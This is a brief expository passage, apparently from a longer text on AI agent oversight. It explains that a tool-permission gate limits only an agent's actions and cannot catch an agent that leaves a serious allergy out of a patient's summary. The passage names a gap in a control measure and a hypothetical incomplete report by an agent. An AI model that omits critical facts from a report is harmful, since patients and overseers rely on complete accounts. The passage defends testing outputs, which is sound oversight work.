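Such a boundary can limit only what an agent does with its tools. If an agent leaves a serious allergy out of a patient's summary, it has used no forbidden tool and taken no unapproved step, so the gate has nothing to block. The maker would still have to test the summaries.
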